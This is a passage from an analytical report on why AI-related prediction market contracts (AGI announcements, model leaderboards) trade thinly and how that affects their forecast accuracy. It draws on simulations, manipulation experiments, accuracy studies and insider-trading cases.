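| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
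| Final spread | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Total volume | $135,239 | $120,057 | $157,395 |

The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the error, compared with about 6 points in Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model. Interest removed an estimated 0.60 points of the added error, or about 83%, but this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. The effect on how much the traders invested was much clearer.

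When the wait grew to two years, the share of wealth invested fell by more than three-quarters, but volume fell by only 11%. If people behaved the same way, locked capital would explain the low open interest in AGI contracts much better than their low volume, and it would explain only a small part of the gap in volume between them and leaderboard contracts.

People may well behave differently from the simulated traders, who never waited two years because the delay was only a number in their instructions. The instructions also described the alternative investments, which a casual bettor may never consider. All the traders came from one model, so they may have reasoned in similar ways. Traders with low risk tolerance rarely took part in pilot runs, and Maresca then left them out, which probably raised the participation figures.

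The simulated traders also had only one contract to bet on, whereas real people can choose not to open an account, or can bet on a game that ends the same day. In the simulation, the outcome was never ambiguous, and no market had a true probability near 45%. The simulation shows that interest payments can influence traders who weigh returns carefully, but it doesn't measure how many such people would want to bet on AGI.

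### Why few people want the bet

Before fees and interest, traders can only win what other traders lose. The main worry in Marginal Revolution's *Five open questions about prediction markets* (2006) is finding uninformed people willing to play such a game when the stock market offers better long-run odds. Hedging partly solves this problem in other markets. For example, a farmer may accept a small expected loss on a wheat contract in return for protection against falling prices.

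An AGI contract is a poor hedge for most people. A translator worried about losing work could buy Yes, but the contract might pay nothing if AI took the work without anyone declaring it AGI. An investor who expects AI to succeed can buy shares in AI companies instead. In *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, Dalen (2026) proposes that professional market makers help more where traders can hedge and the rules are clear, but tests this only on artificial data with those effects built in. Poor hedging value is therefore a plausible reason why long-range AI questions attract so little money, but it has not been tested for AI markets.

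There is more evidence, though indirect, on whether long-range questions attract little money because they are less entertaining. *Prediction markets offer the lure of fast money* (CBS News, 2026) cites experts who say the markets attract young men looking for quick cash and thrills. The popularity of parlays on Kalshi also suggests that customers come to gamble. In *Why Canada shouldn't embrace prediction markets* (UBC News, 2026), Antweiler, who ran a Canadian election market for over two decades, says near-term predictions may be more fun but are less valuable to society. Still, distant AI questions can interest many people. Manifold's question on AI-made movies in 2028 drew thousands of traders, although bets there cost no real money.

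Unclear wording also discourages traders. A leaderboard contract settles by a published ranking, but experts disagree about what would count as AGI, so a trader who is right about the technology can still lose because of the contract's definition. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody objects. A dispute can go to a vote, and the money stays locked until the dispute ends. Gebele and Matthes find that most contracts settle on their scheduled end date, so long disputes are unusual, but they seem more likely over AGI than over most subjects. Polymarket's main AGI contract avoids much of this problem by depending on an announcement from OpenAI, but it also trades little, so clearer wording alone evidently isn't enough to attract money.

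Exchanges also choose which contracts get liquidity rewards. Polymarket pays market makers for posting orders close to the midpoint, with a separate budget for each contract. If orders up to 3 cents away qualify, an order 1 cent away earns four times as much per share as one 2 cents away. Posting orders that close is risky on AGI contracts, where one announcement could move the price sharply and leave the market maker with a losing position that takes years to settle. In August 2026 Polymarket set aside an extra $1 million for crypto contracts lasting between five minutes and four hours. The money was for a one-month program to ease a change in how those contracts settle, so it doesn't show how Polymarket divides its regular rewards.

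An accident in February 2026 suggests that such payments can increase trading in a slow contract. Polymarket had just begun letting users sponsor rewards, and one user mistakenly put $70,000 in rewards on the contract on Jesus returning before 2027. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reports that volume surged. Neither the event nor the payout date had moved closer, so the reward probably caused the increase, though some of the trading may have come from people who only wanted to collect it. The $70,000 was almost as much as the entire volume of Polymarket's AGI contract four months later.

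## Does thin trading make the prices worse forecasts?

Traders correct a wrong price when they can profit from doing so, and the profit on an AGI contract may be very small. In June 2026, Yes shares in Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of the year traded at up to 13 cents. Suppose a burst of excitement had pushed them to 18 cents while a careful trader still put the chance at 13%. That trader could have bought No shares at 82 cents each, with an expected payout of 87 cents. Buying 1,000 shares would have tied up $820 for more than six months for an expected profit of about $50, which is little return for an afternoon of research. It would also have been a large trade for this contract, since the largest of the 25 latest trades on Struct's list was for 118 shares.

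Moving the price is also cheap. Struct showed $9,139 in waiting orders. The following estimates assume that half of this was offers to sell Yes, valued at what a buyer would pay. If the offers were spread evenly between 13 and 99 cents, buying everything below 18 cents would have cost about $270. If they were all below 18 cents, it would have cost about $4,600. The buyer would also have had to post a bid just under 18 cents to raise the displayed midpoint.

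The buyer keeps the shares, so most of that money isn't lost. Someone who pays an average of 15.5 cents for shares worth 13 cents loses about a sixth of what they spent, or roughly $45 to $740.

The cost of moving a price can change a lot over a contract's life. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites research on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, where the price movement caused by an order of a given size fell more than tenfold as the election approached. Similar contracts, such as those for a release question with ten deadlines, can also split buyers and sellers across separate order books. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) lists this problem alongside thin order books and out-of-date prices.

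### Do small pushes last?

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold questions. For each question, they randomly chose to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points or do nothing. Their bets carried no information, so well-informed traders should have reversed the price changes.

Other traders only partly reversed the price changes. Prices recovered fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered more on questions that had more traders, more volume or a counterpart on another forecasting site. A follow-up using Manifold's cash-redeemable currency gave broadly similar results, so the lack of real money doesn't explain the finding.

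This is the best evidence that thin trading lets errors last, but Rasooly and Rozzi randomized only the pushes, not the number of traders, so prices on questions with more traders may have recovered better for some other reason. They also suggest that a much larger push might fade faster because the resulting price would look implausible.

Manifold's prices were found to be well calibrated overall, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Thin trading makes a price easier to distort, but the price can still be a good forecast if nobody distorts it.

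### Comparing busy and quiet contracts

Mancino and colleagues compared the prices of 679 heavily traded Polymarket contracts a week before the outcome with what happened. They scored each contract's "attention" from its volume, number of trades and number of wallets. The price was off by more than 25 points in 19 of the 171 high-attention contracts (11%) and 145 of the other 508 (29%).

A correctly priced contract can still count as a miss. One priced at 60 cents misses by at least 40 points whatever happens, and only contracts priced at 25 cents or less, or at 75 or more, can pass the test. The gap may exist only because the quieter contracts covered more uncertain events. Those contracts were also still heavily traded, with an average volume of about $5.8 million, more than 70 times that of the AGI contract.

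Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied much smaller contracts. Six days before the 2024 US election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives, which drew less than $250,000 in total. The prices had a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.241. The poll-based model from the news site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 on the same races, and a forecast of 50% in every race would have scored 0.25. Kalshi was more accurate than FiveThirtyEight in the presidential and Senate races, which drew more trading. Thin trading is a likely reason for the inaccurate House prices, but traders also had less than a week to price the new contracts.

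Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, found nearly the opposite when they compared whole exchanges, using more than 2,500 contracts from the last five weeks of the same campaign. According to the politics site Good Authority, 93% of contracts did better than chance on PredictIt, a small exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

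Crane and Strumpf rank PredictIt below the bigger exchanges, but only on the national presidential race. PredictIt scored 0.219, and four markets without PredictIt's betting cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better). Because Donald Trump won, the scores mostly reflect how high each market had priced him. They correspond to about 53% on PredictIt and 57% to 59% on the others, and one election isn't enough to tell which was the better forecast. Clinton and Huang cover many more outcomes, but the exchanges listed different contracts, and an exchange that listed more close calls will look less accurate.

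Traders in small markets can also copy prices from large ones. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) studied nine betting platforms during that election. It attributes nearly 85% of price discovery, roughly the process by which prices come to reflect new information, to Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair. Anyone trading a presidential contract elsewhere could look up those prices for free, but people trading AGI contracts have no deep market to copy.

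Qin and Yang report that wider spreads were associated with lower Brier scores, which mean better forecasts, across 1,019 resolved Polymarket contracts. They estimate that a one-cent increase in their spread measure was associated with a score about 0.04 lower. They propose that high trading costs keep casual bettors out of niche contracts and leave the pricing to specialists.

That may be true, but they don't identify the specialists or test whether they caused the difference. Their regression includes the average price but not how close it was to 50 cents, so it can't fully separate easy questions from hard ones. The regression also links one-sided trading, which they note is typical of illiquid contracts, to worse forecasts. Their measure of one-sided trading was missing for the category that includes AI, so the sample probably contains few AI contracts, if any.

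The most relevant comparison for long-range questions is in a 2026 article in the magazine Asterisk by the head of FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasts. It covers both big exchanges from January 2024 to March 2026. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume tended to be more accurate. Shorter contracts showed no statistically significant link between volume and accuracy. One possible reason is that a long contract leaves more time for a neglected price to become inaccurate, while news about a near-term event reaches even casual traders.

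These findings are compatible. Thin trading leaves errors in place for longer but doesn't create them, and a few well-informed people can price a thinly traded contract well. Nobody can tell from the price alone whether they have done so.

None of this evidence covers AI questions that take several years to settle. The Asterisk analysis checked prices no more than 90 days before the outcome, and the election studies covered about a month. The longest category in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* is "more than a month", and within it the results vary by subject. Political prices on Kalshi were much too close to 50%, while entertainment prices were about right. For a 13-cent contract, the paper's slope for politics implies a chance of about 4%, and its slope for entertainment implies about 14%. Both figures leave out a second term in the paper's formula. The paper has no category for AI, so there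 is no way to know which correction fits AI questions.

### How AI contracts have done

On 27 April 2026, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 43% chance of having the top-ranked model at the end of June. With 19 days left, the price had risen to 85%, and Anthropic won. This is weak evidence that traders can predict changes in the ranking, because the leader seldom changes.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists every monthly winner on Polymarket from August 2025 to October 2026. Google won six times, then Anthropic eight times, then Google again. Predicting that the previous month's winner would win again would have been right in 12 of 14 months. Giving that company an 86% chance each month would have produced a Brier score of about 0.12, although nobody could have known in advance that 86% was the best figure to use. Leaderboard traders have to beat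 that score to improve on this simple rule. Their prices for February and October 2026, when the lead changed, are the useful test.

Prices close to the deadline often just reflect the current ranking. On 24 November, six days before the month-end check, Google's price was 97.25%, and it had the top three models, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523.

There is even less evidence on milestone markets. In early 2025, Polymarket traders gave OpenAI a 27% chance of announcing AGI that year, and Kalshi traders gave it 24%. OpenAI made no such announcement, so a forecast of 5% would have scored better, but one outcome isn't enough to show that 27% was unreasonable.

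Forecasters can also do well without trading. The research group Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts of AI test scores for the end of 2025 with the actual scores.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on mathematics and too low on the other two. Their accuracy can't be compared directly with that of a market, because the survey asks for a score and a contract pays on a yes-or-no event. But the survey gives a number for capability itself, which most AI contracts do not.

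### Inside information

Employees of AI companies know things about upcoming releases that other traders can only guess. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets, which it says its rules forbid, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. It used criteria such as account age, trading history and bet size, so some of the flagged traders may only have been bold or lucky.

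One cluster of bets is harder to explain by luck. Thirteen new wallets staked $309,486 before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. That is about four times the total volume of the AGI contract in June 2026.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan, alleges that he used confidential business information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets were on search trends, not AI models (Fortune, 2026).

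Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that both Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information because their bets add a "signal". But Kalshi has also punished insiders. In a case that Fortune (2026) covered in March, Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal regulators after he traded about $4,000 on videos made by his employer.

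Insiders can make a price more accurate because their trading moves it towards the truth before the public knows. But everyone who trades against them loses, and market makers have to charge for that risk. Suppose a model release is 50% likely, and one trader in ten knows whether it will happen while the other nine buy or sell at random.

- If the release is coming, 55% of orders are to buy Yes: 10% from insiders and half of the remaining 90%.
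- If it isn't coming, only 45% are to buy Yes.
- A Yes share that a market maker sells is therefore worth 55 cents on average, and one that the market maker buys is worth 45.

The market maker must ask at least 55 cents and bid no more than 45 to avoid losing money. The spread is 10 cents even though nine traders in ten have no inside information. If one trader in five were an insider, it would be 20 cents.

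Ordinary traders pay that spread, and some will stop trading. The price may then become more accurate just before a release, while the order book gets thinner during the months before it. AGI contracts that depend on an OpenAI announcement seem especially exposed to insider trading, because the people who would decide on the announcement work at one company. It is not known how many traders avoid AI contracts for this reason.

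### What the contracts pay on

Deeper trading would bring a price closer to the probability of the event defined in the contract, but readers may care about a different event. The leaderboard contracts use the text ranking on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. For the December 2026 contracts, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31 and Polymarket checks it at noon. If the leader changes between those times, the two contracts could have different results. If two companies are still tied after Polymarket's other tiebreakers, Polymarket chooses the winner by alphabetical order.

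Kalshi's contracts also differ from Polymarket's in naming a model rather than a company. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models on Kalshi's list came first, so all of its contracts for those months settled as No. Polymarket paid out on Anthropic for July and September and on Google for October. A reader who took Kalshi's contracts as a complete list of possible winners would have misread the prices, however much money traders had put into them.

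The ranking is also a narrow measure. Arena has separate leaderboards for coding and images, so a model can lead one of those and still lose the contract. The Asterisk article says that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure of the best model, and that people choosing an AI supplier or writing regulation probably couldn't learn much from these markets.

AGI contracts have a bigger gap between wording and capability. Polymarket's contract depends on an announcement by OpenAI. The company could announce AGI early for publicity, or build it and never announce it. In early 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance of an announcement that year at 24% to 27%, while a Manifold question on AGI itself stood at 14%. Either Polymarket traders expected a premature announcement or the two groups of traders disagreed. More money in the Polymarket contract would not have shown which explanation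 was correct.

Combining several sources doesn't remove the problem, because their questions may define AGI differently. In early 2025, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without trading, was about mid-2030. Manifold users put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 47%. But the Metaculus question required robotics skills and minimum scores on named tests, while the Manifold question required a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, so an average of the two forecasts wouldn't be a forecast of either event.

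Weighting the sources by liquidity doesn't work either, because Metaculus has no trading and Manifold's trading is in mana, its play money. The weights need another basis, such as past accuracy or how closely each question matches the event of interest. Equal weights would give a thinly traded contract a lot of influence. If the AGI contract were one of four equally weighted sources, pushing its price up by 5 points would raise the average by 1.25 points, and would still cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.
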